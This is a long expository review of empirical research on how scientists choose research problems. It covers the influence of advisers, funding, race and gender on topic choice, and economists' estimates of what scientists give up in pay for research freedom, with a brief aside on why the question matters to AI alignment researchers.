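# How Scientists Choose Research Problems: The Empirical Evidence

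## What problem choice means and how researchers observe it

Problem choice is the decision to work on one research question rather than another. Together, scientists' choices shape what people learn about the world and what they leave unexamined. Scientists usually attribute their own choices to curiosity or a sense of which problems are good. Sociologists started looking for other influences in the 1930s. Economists later asked about incentives, and more recently computer scientists have begun to track thousands of researchers at once through databases of their papers.

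Scientists choose problems at three levels. The broadest is the field, such as neuroscience. Within a field are topics, which are groups of related questions that people can spend years on. Within a topic are projects, each a single piece of work that ends in a paper if it succeeds. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) mentions a 2007 article showing that a small protein fragment, NAPVSIPQ, protects nerve cells against kainic acid, which is toxic to them. The field is neuroscience, the topic is substances that protect nerve cells from damage, and the project is testing this fragment against kainic acid.

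Changing what one studies takes much more time and effort at some levels than at others. Leaving neuroscience for immunology might take years of retraining. Moving from protective substances to the study of memory would mean new methods and new colleagues, while swapping kainic acid for another poison might take a few weeks. An influence can also affect one level but not another. New grant money, for example, may draw neuroscientists to a topic without drawing any immunologists into neuroscience. So a claim that scientists "rarely change" what they study means little without a specified level.

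Two terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Research taste is a researcher's judgement, often hard to put into words, about which problems are worth working on. Taste for science is an economist's term for valuing free choice of topics, publication and peer recognition for their own sake. A chemist who turns down a better-paid company job so that she can run her own research has a taste for science, but she may still have poor research taste and choose bad problems.

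In *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon wrote that scientists rarely discuss problem choice and expect newcomers to learn it alone or by watching their teachers. He worried that people therefore choose whatever will get them into valued journals, and from there into a job and tenure. He offers this as his own impression, but if he is right, researchers may have trouble telling their own judgement apart from habits they picked up from an adviser.

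How scientists choose problems matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, because they disagree about how far to trust research taste. They often have to choose between lines of work whose value depends on future AI systems, which nobody can test yet, so an experienced person's sense of what is promising may be the best guide available. If scientists in older fields mostly work on what their advisers worked on, what their equipment allows and what pays, and sincerely call the result taste, then alignment researchers have some reason to distrust their own sense of what is promising. They would have less reason to distrust it if good judgement turned out to guide scientists' choices even when money and equipment favour other problems.

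### How the question arose

The sociologist Robert K. Merton opened the subject in his 1938 monograph *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England*. He wanted to explain shifts in the "foci of interest", and asked whether the choice of problems was "a wholly personal concern" or whether social forces limited and guided it. He credited the question to Hyman Levy, one of a group of left-wing British scientists who were then arguing about what science was for. *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) describes his method. Merton first went through 6,034 entries in a dictionary of national biography and found that the English elite had turned toward science around the middle of the century. He then examined roughly two thousand articles from 1665 to 1702 in the Royal Society's journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, to see how attention moved among the sciences and among the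 problems within each.

Merton gave a good deal of weight to practical needs. Storer, in his *Introduction* to Merton's collected papers, names military technology, mining and navigation. Merton's favourite illustration, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces, was the search for a way to find longitude at sea. A navigator can work out his longitude by comparing local time with the time at his home port, since the Earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, but no clock of the day kept good enough time on a rolling ship. Astronomers therefore had a practical reason to study the motion of the moon, which could serve as a clock, and instrument makers had a reason to improve watches. The Royal Society's *An Account Of the going of the two Watches at Sea* records one trial of watches at sea, from 28 April to 4 September 1663.

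Few people took up this part of the book. Merton later estimated that nine in ten discussions of the book dealt only with his chapters on Puritanism and the rise of science. Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist at Columbia University, argued in *The Other Merton Thesis* (1989) that this neglect had skewed readers' understanding of the whole. She had already treated problem choice as a distinct subject in a 1978 article, *Theory Choice and Problem Choice in Science*. Theory choice, which philosophers of science had written about at length, means deciding which of several rival explanations to accept. Problem choice comes earlier, and evidence does less to correct it, because a false theory will eventually fail a test but no experiment can show that a scientist should have studied something else. Two chemists can agree on every accepted theory in their field and still spend their careers on different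 problems.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1975), in *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, described science as a struggle for authority among producers whose only customers tend to be their own competitors. *O campo científico* (Bourdieu, 1976), the Portuguese translation of a later version of the essay, treats the choice of topic as an investment whose return is recognition. In this account, researchers gather on the problems their colleagues consider most important, because a result there brings the most recognition. Crowding then lowers the average return, and some researchers leave for less prestigious problems with fewer rivals.

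In Bourdieu's view, scientists need not work this out consciously, because the problems that strike them as interesting are already those with a good chance of interesting others. The idea is a serious one, but it can't be tested without numbers for how large the return is and how many rivals there are, since it fits both scientists who work on popular problems and those who avoid them.

The competition that Bourdieu described depends on the priority rule, the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. A team that independently reaches the same result a month later, with equal care, gets much less credit. Concern with being first goes back to the beginnings of organised science. From 1661 the Royal Society had papers copied into Register Books to establish who had first reached an idea or discovery. Bourdieu borrowed an observation from Fred Reif, who wrote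 about competition among scientists in 1961. Reif observed that a researcher who opens a journal and finds the results he had almost reached is nearly always upset, although the problem is as interesting as before. Curiosity alone would not produce that reaction. Under the priority rule, a problem's value to a scientist depends partly on who else is working on it and how far along they are.

Scientists also face a conflict over how far to stray from what is known. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called it the "essential tension". In his account, textbooks and worked examples teach students which problems matter and how to solve them, and science advances mostly because scientists extend the tradition they learned this way. Some of them must also break with that tradition when it stops working, so a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast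 to some degree. Foster and colleagues, who measured the tension in biomedical papers, describe it as a career problem. A steady flow of modest papers secures a job, whereas high standing comes from original work that may fail or may make a scientist look idle for years. Their examples of scientists who looked idle are Andrew Wiles, while he was proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and Frederick Sanger, while he was developing his DNA sequencing method.

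### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the large studies rely on publication records, which show what scientists actually worked on. One way to turn these records into a list of choices is to use the topic labels that authors attach to their papers. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports that Boleslaw Szymanski of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and his co-authors did this for physics, using about 500,000 articles from the journals of the American Physical Society over thirty years. Each article had about three labels on average, drawn from a scheme of 10 main topics and 67 narrower areas, so the labels on a physicist's successive papers show how their research topics changed.

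Foster and colleagues looked at content instead. They took 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the database of the US National Library of Medicine, whose staff note the chemicals that each article deals with. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article, which produced a network of 181,078 chemicals by 2008. In such a network, the 2007 paper on nerve cells adds a link between the protein fragment and kainic acid. By checking whether anyone had published that link before, the researchers can tell whether the project repeated a known relationship or tried a new one.

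Records of this kind cover huge numbers of people over decades and don't depend on scientists' memories or their wish to make a good impression. But the measurements are cruder than they look. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that two chemicals can appear in the same abstract without having much to do with each other, and that the library's indexing rules changed over time. Szymanski's team followed only the 14,715 physicists who had published more than 16 papers, which leaves out everyone who quit early, possibly including people whose change of topic went badly. Grant applications help a little because they also show work that scientists proposed but never got funded. However, scientists write applications to please funders, so a proposal may differ from what they would most like to study.

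Surveys and interviews are used to ask scientists why they chose a problem. A paper on kainic acid doesn't show whether its authors were following a hunch, following an adviser's suggestion or using a supply left over from another experiment. Interviews are also one of the few ways to learn about projects that a scientist considered and dropped. But people forget, tidy up the story, and prefer creditable motives to embarrassing ones. More fundamentally, if the prospect of recognition shapes what a scientist finds interesting, as Bourdieu argued, she can honestly say she chose a problem because it interested her and still leave out the cause. *Research topic choice*, a literature review by Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), treats how far stated reasons diverge from observed choices as an open question.

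Natural experiments come closest to showing what causes what. In a natural experiment, an event outside scientists' control changes conditions for some of them but not for similar others, and a researcher compares the two groups. To use invented figures, suppose a government unexpectedly doubles funding for research on one disease and leaves funding for a similar disease unchanged. Papers on the first disease rise from 1,000 a year to 1,300, and papers on the second rise from 1,000 to 1,100. The second disease suggests that about 100 of the first disease's extra papers would have appeared anyway, so the money accounts for roughly the other 200. This estimate holds only if the two literatures would otherwise have grown at the same pace, and much of the argument over any natural experiment is about whether that kind of assumption is plausible.

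Such events are rare, and researchers can't choose where they happen. An unexpected budget change or the sudden death of a leading scientist may reveal a lot about the people it affected but little about anyone else. The comparison also doesn't show what the scientists were thinking. The extra 200 papers might come from scientists who had always wanted to study the disease and could now afford to, or from others who would have preferred to study something else.

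### What the evidence misses

Failed projects are the largest gap in the publication record. A project that scientists abandon, or that yields no publishable results, usually leaves no paper, and Foster and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study. If 100 scientists chose safe projects and 100 chose risky ones, and 80 of the safe projects but only 20 of the risky ones led to a paper, a count of papers would suggest that scientists prefer safe projects by four to one.

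The same gap makes risky work look more rewarding than it is, because failed projects are left out. Suppose one in five risky projects is published and collects 20 citations, while four in five safe projects are published and collect 10 each. Published risky papers then have twice as many citations as safe ones, but the average across all attempts is 4 citations for a risky project and 8 for a safe one. Real failure rates are mostly unknown, so researchers have to make assumptions about them to estimate the rewards of risk.

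Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from later authors, which can differ from its importance. A paper may be cited often because many people work nearby, because it contains a convenient method, or because others want to refute it, and important work sometimes goes unnoticed for years. Citations are a better measure of reward, since hiring and promotion committees look at them, but this also means they can influence the choices under study. The economist Olszewski points out that judging researchers by citations gives them an incentive to look for projects that generate citations. A finding that some kind of project is highly cited is therefore decent evidence about careers but much weaker evidence about what science needed.

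Finally, a topic can be well rewarded without the rewards being the reason scientists chose it. Able scientists may choose a topic because it interests them and then win prizes because they are able. A new instrument may make a topic easier to work on and more likely to produce striking results, so that scientists and rewards arrive at about the same time.

Shapin (1988), in *Understanding the Merton Thesis*, quotes Merton's concession that scientists' interests might have been much the same without any pressure from commerce or war, because many of the same problems also arose within science. Astronomers, for instance, had their own reasons to want a good theory of the moon's motion, whether or not it helped anyone find longitude. Merton claimed only that outside needs played some part, and he would have needed a comparable country with astronomers but no ships to estimate how large that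 part was.

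## How training, advisers and background shape scientists' interests

Most scientists meet their first serious research problem as doctoral students, when they know too little to compare it with the alternatives. By then, other people's decisions have already narrowed their options. A department admits the student, she joins a laboratory, and its head has grants that pay for particular projects. She works on one of them for several years and learns its methods. She may never pick a problem from a list, even when she later looks for one of her own. She tends to notice problems that those methods could solve, including some that would never have occurred to a student trained in a neighboring laboratory.

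### From admission to a first topic

For *Drivers of Research Topic Selection for Engineering Doctoral Students* (2017), Mosyjowski, Daly and Peters interviewed 53 students at 19 universities about how they came to their topics. Eighteen gave mainly intrinsic reasons, meaning the subject itself interested them, and 32 gave mainly extrinsic ones. Of these 32, ten had taken what their adviser assigned, twelve had found something they liked within limits set by a grant or an employer, and ten had been free to choose but had another goal, such as finishing quickly. The other three students had started on an assigned project and later chose one out of interest.

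One student, whom the researchers call Steven, described his path as a series of "almost random" events. He applied to several programmes without a strong idea of what he wanted to study, and went into the field of the department that accepted him. His adviser there gave him a funded project, and the contract described his task in about five sentences.

Even students who felt free to choose their own topics depended on funding. Ursula could follow her own interests because her fellowship didn't depend on her adviser's grants, and Paul could because the senior professors he worked with had plenty of funding. Rich also had a fellowship that let him study anything, but he still asked his adviser for a topic, explaining, "I don't know how to pick a research project."

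Students who had spent at least five years out of education were the most likely to arrive with a problem of their own. Thirteen of the 27 in this group gave intrinsic reasons, compared with 5 of the 26 who had come more or less straight from a first degree. Michelle, for example, had worked as a practitioner for 12 years and already knew which environmental problem she wanted to tackle. Because the researchers deliberately recruited returning students, the overall share of intrinsic reasons is probably higher than in an ordinary engineering department. Engineering projects are also expensive, and students in cheaper fields may have more freedom.

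A much larger survey seems to suggest the opposite. Pavliuk (2026), in *Do Thesis Topics Matter*, analysed answers from 1,539 doctoral students at 161 Russian universities, who rated statements about their thesis topic from 1 to 4. Ratings averaged 3.52 for strong personal interest and 3.22 for personal choice, but only 2.86 for fit with the supervisor's research. However, the students were rating topics they already had, in a system that fixes topics early and makes them hard to change, so their answers can't show whether the interest came before the topic or after.

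The engineering interviews suggest that interest often develops after scientists start working on a problem. Victor took his project mainly for the funding, and partly because his adviser believed in it. Within a day or two he was full of ideas and could imagine spending three years on it. If he had filled in the Russian questionnaire a year later, he would presumably have reported, truthfully, a strong personal interest. Kristen's adviser had introduced her to her research area 15 years earlier, when she was an undergraduate. She worked in it for years, came to love it, and returned to the same adviser for her doctorate. By then, her interests were hard to separate from his.

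### What students take from their advisers

*Research independence* (2024) used an algorithm to compare the abstracts of 42,630 French doctoral theses in science, engineering and mathematics, from 2004 to 2013, with the abstracts of papers that the students' advisers published around the same time. It scored each thesis by its similarity to the adviser's closest paper. Many theses were very similar to an adviser's paper, and the average similarity rose over the decade.

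Two students of one professor illustrate the scores. The first wrote about the buckling of pressurised tubes, and her thesis scored 0.94 against the professor's paper on inflatable tubes, where 1 would mean identical content. The second modelled the growth of marine organisms on structures such as oil platforms. Her thesis was closest to the same paper, at 0.85, which made her unusually independent for this sample. But she also built mathematical models of a physical process, as her professor did. A student can leave her adviser's subject and still keep his way of working, which will affect the problems she notices next.

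This last step, that skills affect which problems scientists notice, has the least evidence because nobody records the problems they miss. One of the engineering students, John, did say that he picked a problem close to his experience and skills.

Similarity between a thesis and an adviser's work also doesn't prove that the adviser influenced the student. Students look for advisers who share their interests, and Michelle's programme gave her one who was already studying her problem. Her thesis might seem to come from her adviser even though she brought the idea with her. Productive advisers also have more papers for a thesis to resemble, which raises the similarity score whether or not they influenced the student.

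In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed about half a million pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics over whole careers. They sorted each pair's papers into topics and checked which topics only the mentee had published on. In all three fields, mentees who worked only on topics their mentor had never published on were the smallest group. Early in their careers, the other mentees earned the fewest citations from their own new topics, and it took about 20 years for these topics to bring in more citations than their mentor's main topics.

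These figures probably overstate somewhat how much mentees inherit their topics from mentors. A topic counts as shared if the mentor ever published on it, even as a co-author of a paper that was the mentee's idea. The sample also includes only scientists with at least 20 articles, so it leaves out anyone who worked on topics their mentor hadn't and soon left research.

Young scientists have some reason to stay close to their training topics at first. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 239,931 mentor-mentee pairs in the biosciences in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*. Scientists who kept ten percentage points more of their training topics in the first three years after training published 3.7% more papers in highly cited journals in years four to ten. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker over a longer period. But newcomers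 who see colleagues do well on familiar topics could easily conclude that those topics are the interesting ones.

Students may also learn from their advisers how much to choose their own research problems. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, studied the life sciences in Japan and concluded that training styles, and the degree of independence they produce, pass from one generation to the next. An adviser who assigns every question may train excellent experimenters who have had little practice finding questions and who later run their own laboratories the same way.

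### Race and topic at the NIH

Scientists' backgrounds may influence their interests long before they begin research. The most detailed evidence on race comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) examined 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 for the R01, a grant for projects that scientists propose themselves. The NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists. The researchers looked for the source of this gap at six points, including topic choice, the reviewers' scores and the decision to resubmit.

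To study topics, they used software to sort the applications into 150 clusters by wording. Eight clusters held 37.5% of the applications from Black scientists, and six of those eight had award rates significantly below average. Words such as "disparity", "socioeconomic" and "adolescent" were typical of these clusters. Across all applicants, award rates ranged from 7.5% for a cluster on ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one on the sense of smell.

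Topic explains more of the gap at some stages of review than at others. Reviewers first choose roughly the better half of applications for discussion, and this step contributed more to the gap than any other. Black applicants were 8.6 percentage points less likely to have their applications chosen, and accounting for topic only reduced that difference to 8.2 points. Among applications that were discussed, accounting for topic reduced the difference in award rates by about 21%, from 3.2 points to 2.5. *Intersectional inequalities in science* (2022) cites this work as showing that topic largely explains the NIH gap, which is a far stronger claim than these results support.

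Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers simply preferred some topics. *Research topic contributes to persistent gap in NIH research grants* (2019) reports that Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, called the less-funded topics "vitally important" and wanted to know whether reviewers were biased against them or whether the methods in those fields needed improvement.

Michael Lauer, who co-wrote the study, later reanalysed the data with other colleagues and reached a different explanation. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, point out that the NIH runs 24 separate competitions, because each of its grant-giving institutes and centres has its own budget and makes its own awards. They took the 96,697 entirely new applications and picked out the 15 topics that accounted for half of the applications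 from Black scientists. Reviewers treated these topics much like the others. They discussed 47.2% of the applications on these topics and 45.8% of those on other topics, and the median scores were 40 and 39 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90.

But applications on these topics went more often to institutes that funded a small share of what they received. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5% of its new applications. The National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, which received almost 15% of its applications from Black scientists, funded 6.2%. Once Lauer and colleagues took each institute's award rate into account, topic no longer predicted funding. Award rates seem a better explanation than reviewers' dislike of the topics, since the reviews were so similar.

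It still leaves most of the racial gap unexplained. In their analysis, the statistical association between race and funding shrank by 5% after adjusting for topic and by 14% after adjusting for the institutes' award rates. (The 5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 21%, which applied only to discussed applications and came from a model with many more controls.)

Neither study examined why Black scientists propose these topics more often. Some may want to improve health in communities they know. Others may have had fewer options. Hoppe and colleagues found that 33.9% of Black applicants worked at institutions in the lowest fifth for NIH funding, compared with 22.0% of white applicants. A scientist there might be able to run a study of teenagers' health but not a large animal laboratory.

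### Gender, interest and opportunity

Gender raises the same difficulty. Men and women tend to study different topics in fields including management, medicine, economics and language processing, according to the literature review in *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Convergence among Collaborating Scholars* (2026). A common explanation, which *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) also describes, is that women are on average more interested in people and men in things.

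Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Double Bind*, found a pattern that looks much like this among 12,945 social scientists with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Women made up 31% of the group. They held less than 20% of the grants on brain and perception research and on models and methods, but more than their overall share on children and families. However, the data include only grant winners, so few women may appear under a topic because few wanted to study it, few got the necessary training, or those who applied were turned down.

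Ding and colleagues also estimated how much each group's output rose after a grant. In topics where men predominated, women's publications rose by 87% and men's by 62%. In topics where women predominated, men's rose by 111% and women's by 44%. This pattern would arise if people in the minority had to meet a higher standard to get in, because those who succeeded would be unusually strong. It would also arise if only the most committed people chose topics where they would be in the minority, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

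Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began admitting women. Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, used these changes as a natural experiment to estimate the effect on research, and found that publications on gender-related subjects rose by 44%. Some of the increase came from newly arrived researchers, more of whom were women or already interested in such topics, but much of it came from men who were already there and changed what they studied.

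Those men had presumably been free to study gender before. Truffa and Wong think the main reason for the change was contact with more diverse students and colleagues, which would mean that the people scientists work with can change their interests well after their training ends. Opportunity may also have played a part, since much of the new work was about female subjects, and psychologists who recruited undergraduates for experiments would suddenly have had women among their volunteers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that men and women come to science with fixed interests.

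### Whether an inherited taste is a bad guide

A scientist who finishes a doctorate convinced that his problem is important would probably be just as convinced about a different problem if another department had accepted him. This doesn't mean that his problem is unimportant, because training can also teach good judgement. Radiologists, for example, learn to recognise tumours by being taught, and people don't trust them less for that.

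To conclude that a learned taste is a bad guide, we must also assume that the scientist would have acquired it whether or not the problem was any good. That would be true if advisers passed on good and bad problems alike and students grew fond of whatever they were given. But if advisers dropped poor problems over the years and students lost interest in projects that made no progress, an inherited taste would reflect some of the adviser's experience, and a beginner like Rich would be sensible to borrow it.

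Some evidence suggests that advisers' topics are at least a good place to start. Xing and colleagues found that mentees whose work was moderately different from their mentor's were cited more than those whose work was very similar or very different. But citations are weak evidence that the topics were better.

The premise looks more plausible for topics that reach students through grants. Lauer and colleagues' results imply that a topic's chance of funding depends heavily on which institute handles it. An institute's award rate depends partly on its budget and how many people apply, which have little to do with whether a particular problem is good. Hoppe and colleagues also found that grants on the least-funded topics typically led to more influential papers than grants on the most-funded ones, using a citation measure that compares each paper with others in its area. Reviewers' scores did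 not predict which grants would lead to influential papers, so it is less likely that this difference arose because tougher competition let through only the best proposals on the least-funded topics. A student who comes to love whatever topic her adviser has money for may therefore have interests shaped by budgets as well as by the quality of the problems.

Agreement among scientists is also less informative when they trained under the same adviser, even if that adviser had excellent taste in problems. If ten former students of one adviser all think a problem is promising, they may be repeating a single opinion. Agreement among ten scientists from unrelated laboratories would be much better evidence.

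## Scientists' intrinsic motives and what they give up for freedom

A scientist may care enough about her interests to accept lower pay for the chance to pursue them. If so, employers who don't let her choose her own research problems should have to pay her more. Economists have looked for this difference in salaries, and other researchers have asked scientists what they want from their work.

A motive is intrinsic when the reward comes from the work itself, and extrinsic when it comes from other people, as with pay, promotion and praise. Taste for science includes both kinds of motive, so a scientist can have a strong taste for science and mostly want praise.

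### Ways to measure a motive

Rating scales are the easiest method to use. A researcher asks scientists to rate how important independence is in a job, from 1 to 4. Thousands of people can each do this in a few minutes, but nothing stops them from rating everything as very important.

Choosing between hypothetical jobs forces scientists to trade pay against freedom. Suppose a chemist says she would need at least $90,000 to join a company that lets her publish, and $100,000 to join an otherwise identical company that doesn't. She is then valuing the freedom to publish at $10,000. But because no real salary is at stake, she can name a figure she wouldn't hold to if she needed the money.

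Real job offers are better in this respect because they include salaries that employers were willing to pay. But they are hard to collect, and two real jobs nearly always differ in more than one way.

### Several offers to the same person

The best-known estimate, from the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), uses real job offers. Williams (2015) goes through his method and results in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

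Stern had to account for two opposing effects on pay. Scientists who enjoy taking part in open science should accept less money for a job that allows it, but companies that allow it may also get more out of their researchers and share some of the gain with them. In his model, a scientist of ability γ earns γ(φβ − α) more in a job that allows open science than in one that doesn't. Here β is the extra value the company gets from open science, φ is the share of that value she can bargain for, and α is the value she puts on open science. Her pay is lower only if α is larger than φβ. If she values open science at $25,000 a year and bargains for $10,000 of the company's gain, her salary falls by $15,000, so the pay cut understates what she would have been willing to give up.

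Differences in ability can also hide what scientists give up to publish. Suppose Anna, a biologist, could earn $120,000 in a job that doesn't let her publish or $102,000 in one that does. Ben, a less productive biologist, could earn $80,000 or $68,000. Both would lose 15% by choosing to publish. Anna takes the job with publishing and Ben takes the one without. An economist who sees only the jobs they took will find that the scientist who publishes earns $22,000 more, and may conclude that companies pay extra for publishing.

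Stern solved this problem by finding people who had several job offers at once. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship, a temporary research job after the doctorate, at leading universities and medical centres. Sixty-six had more than one offer for a long-term job, which gave him 164 offers. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to publish, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects.

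In simplified form, he estimated

log(salary of offer j to person i) = aᵢ + b × Sᵢⱼ + other features of the job,

where S measures how science-oriented the job is. The term aᵢ stands for everything about a person that stays the same across her offers, including her ability. Comparing her offers only with each other cancels it out. Anna's offers and Ben's would both give a b of about −0.16, the logarithm of 0.85, although Anna earns far more than Ben.

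Science-oriented jobs seemed to pay slightly more when Stern compared offers across people, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but they paid less when he compared offers to the same person. Williams highlights an estimate of −0.19 and describes it as a discount of about 20% (an exact conversion gives 17%). The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs, so it doesn't merely reflect universities paying less than companies. He also found that jobs with more freedom to choose projects ranked lower on pay. Of his findings, this one bears most directly on problem choice, since a company can let its scientists publish and still tell them what to study.

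The sample was only 66 biologists from elite institutions. Comparing offers made to the same person also doesn't control for other differences between the jobs. If companies that allow publishing also offer safer jobs or nicer colleagues, scientists may accept part of the lower pay in exchange for those things. Stern asked detailed questions about the jobs to adjust for some of these differences. He also checked whether science-oriented employers were making less serious offers, and found little sign of it.

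Williams raises the most important objection here, which is that nothing in the paper rules out career concerns. Future employers can judge a scientist by her publications, but they may learn very little from secret work. A biologist who takes an $85,000 job where she can publish over a $100,000 job where she can't may be giving up money now to get a better-paid job five years later.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

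Later work with hypothetical jobs suggests that many scientists would not accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some were unwilling to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

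Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, an extended abstract from the same project, explains how they measured this in 1,400 junior life scientists. Each respondent gave the lowest salary at which they would accept various company research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. The differences between these salaries show the price each person puts on being able to publish, whereas Stern could estimate only an average. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

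These results don't really contradict Stern's. Candidates who trained at top institutions, or who thought themselves especially able, put a higher price on publishing. Stern's biologists came from top institutions, so it is risky to apply his 20% to scientists in general. Sauermann and Roach also found that the able candidates expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish. An employer therefore has to pay them more than other scientists even if it allows publishing, and more still if it doesn't. Anna likewise costs more than Ben in either kind of job.

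Candidates also wanted to publish for different reasons. In the 2011 version of their paper, Sauermann and Roach list advancing science and moving to better-paid jobs alongside peer recognition. So at least some scientists do have the career motive that Williams worried about. *The Price of Silence* points out that scientists who publish for the sake of future pay may later ask for more money or leave, while those who value openness for itself may go on accepting lower pay.

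Scientists also sort themselves by motive before any company makes them an offer. For *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about their career preferences and their "taste for science", meaning their desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities. A company that keeps its results secret may therefore have to pay scientists little extra to accept this, because many of its applicants never cared much about publishing. The survey can't show whether the students' tastes came before their career preferences, though. A student who doubts she will get a university post may decide that independence matters less to her because that makes the disappointment easier to accept.

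### Motives and results

If motives influence what scientists do, people with different motives should produce different work. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, tested this on 1,707 people with doctorates who did research and development in American companies. These scientists and engineers rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge came first, averaging 3.75, followed by independence at 3.56 and salary at 3.49. Contribution to society came last at 3.25. The averages span only half a point, as one would expect if people find it easy to say that everything matters.

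Scientists who valued challenge and independence one standard deviation more (about half a point) had 19% more patent applications. Those who valued salary one standard deviation more had 15.9% more. Scientists who cared more about responsibility had fewer, and caring about society was not clearly related to the number of applications.

People who worked longer hours filed more patents, but accounting for hours hardly changed the relationship between motives and patenting. Sauermann and Cohen infer that motives affect how people work. They suggest that someone who likes a challenge may think harder or more creatively about a given problem, or may choose harder problems with more valuable results. Only the second explanation involves problem choice, and they had no data on projects to test it.

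A larger sample gives some indirect support to the second route, in which motives work through the choice of projects. In an earlier version of the paper, Sauermann and Cohen (2008) studied 11,014 industrial scientists and engineers, many without doctorates. Those who cared more about job security had fewer patent applications, possibly because they chose safe projects. The desire for challenge went with more patents in basic and applied research but had no clear effect in development, where staff probably have less say over what they work on. This difference may also arise because creativity matters more in research, however, and the desire for independence had a stronger effect in development, which fits the idea less well.

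Success may also create the motive. An engineer with ten patents may come to enjoy hard problems because she keeps solving them. The 2010 paper compared ratings from 2001 with patents reported in 2003, but the patent count covered the previous five years, so some patents came before the ratings. Sauermann and Cohen reply more convincingly that the ratings were fairly stable, with 77% of people giving challenge the same score two years later, and that changes in the ratings were unrelated to patenting.

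Patent counts are also a poor measure of what kind of inventions people made. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* links survey answers from industrial scientists and engineers to their patents. The patents of those who cared most about challenge, independence and contributing to society were more novel and had more impact. Working with academics accounted for part of the difference in impact. These results are what one would expect if such people chose less conventional problems, but they may instead have found less conventional solutions to ordinary ones.

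### Gold, ribbon and puzzle

University scientists already have a good deal of freedom, so their motives may show more about how they use it. Lam (2010), in *What motivates academic scientists to engage in research commercialization*, asked why some of them patent their work or start companies. She used three labels from earlier work on scientists' rewards: "gold" for money, "ribbon" for reputation and career, and "puzzle" for the satisfaction of solving problems. She interviewed 36 senior academics and sent a survey to about 3,100 scientists at five leading British research universities, 24% of whom replied.

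Money motivated far fewer of these scientists than reputation and career rewards did. Most who did commercial work used it to get resources for their research and professional goals, and many also enjoyed the puzzles it gave them. Their motives depended on their views of commerce. Scientists who wanted to keep universities and business apart tended to take part for the sake of their reputations and careers. One bioscientist who sought company funding kept joking that he was "selling his soul". Those who saw no conflict between science and business enjoyed the work for its own sake and were also more interested in the money. Nearly half of those involved held views somewhere in between.

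Lam's respondents were explaining why they dealt with industry, not how they chose research problems. But her results suggest that publication records may not reveal scientists' motives. Two professors might found similar companies based on similar research, one to pay for the laboratory she needs to build her reputation and the other because he likes building things. Scientists may also have motives beyond the three Lam identified. In *Not in the job description*, a study of more than 2,000 American academics, Cohen, Sauermann and Stephan (2020) criticise earlier work for concentrating on recognition, challenge and money and ignoring the desire to have an impact on others.

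### Whether scientists give honest answers

Surveys will exaggerate intrinsic motives if scientists say they work for the challenge because it sounds better than working for the money. Sauermann and Cohen accept that this could have inflated their averages, but they argue that their results on patents are fairly safe. Nobody asked the respondents to explain their patents, so they had no particular reason to choose motives that would justify their patent counts. Contributing to society also sounds at least as admirable as enjoying a challenge, so if flattering answers explained the results, both motives should have been associated with more patents, but only challenge was.

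This defence seems right for comparisons between scientists. If every scientist overstates how much she values challenge by half a point, the average is wrong but the differences between scientists are still correct. Such overstatement wouldn't affect the finding that people who value challenge patent more, but it could affect the finding that scientists value challenge more than salary. The defence also applies less well to Lam's study, because she asked people directly why they did something that some of their colleagues disapprove of. She found that money matters little, but this could be partly because respondents wanted to look good. Still, many admitted to wanting reputation and resources, which aren't especially admirable motives either.

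Stern's results are less exposed to this problem because his biologists reported salaries and terms of employment instead of describing their own characters. A biologist's flattering view of why she wants to publish doesn't change the salary she was offered. Salaries don't show her reasons, though, so this method provides the least evidence about motives even though it is the hardest to fake.

### What freedom is for

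The evidence doesn't show that scientists who make sacrifices for freedom use it to follow their own research taste. A scientist may insist on choosing her own problems and then choose the ones her colleagues are working on.

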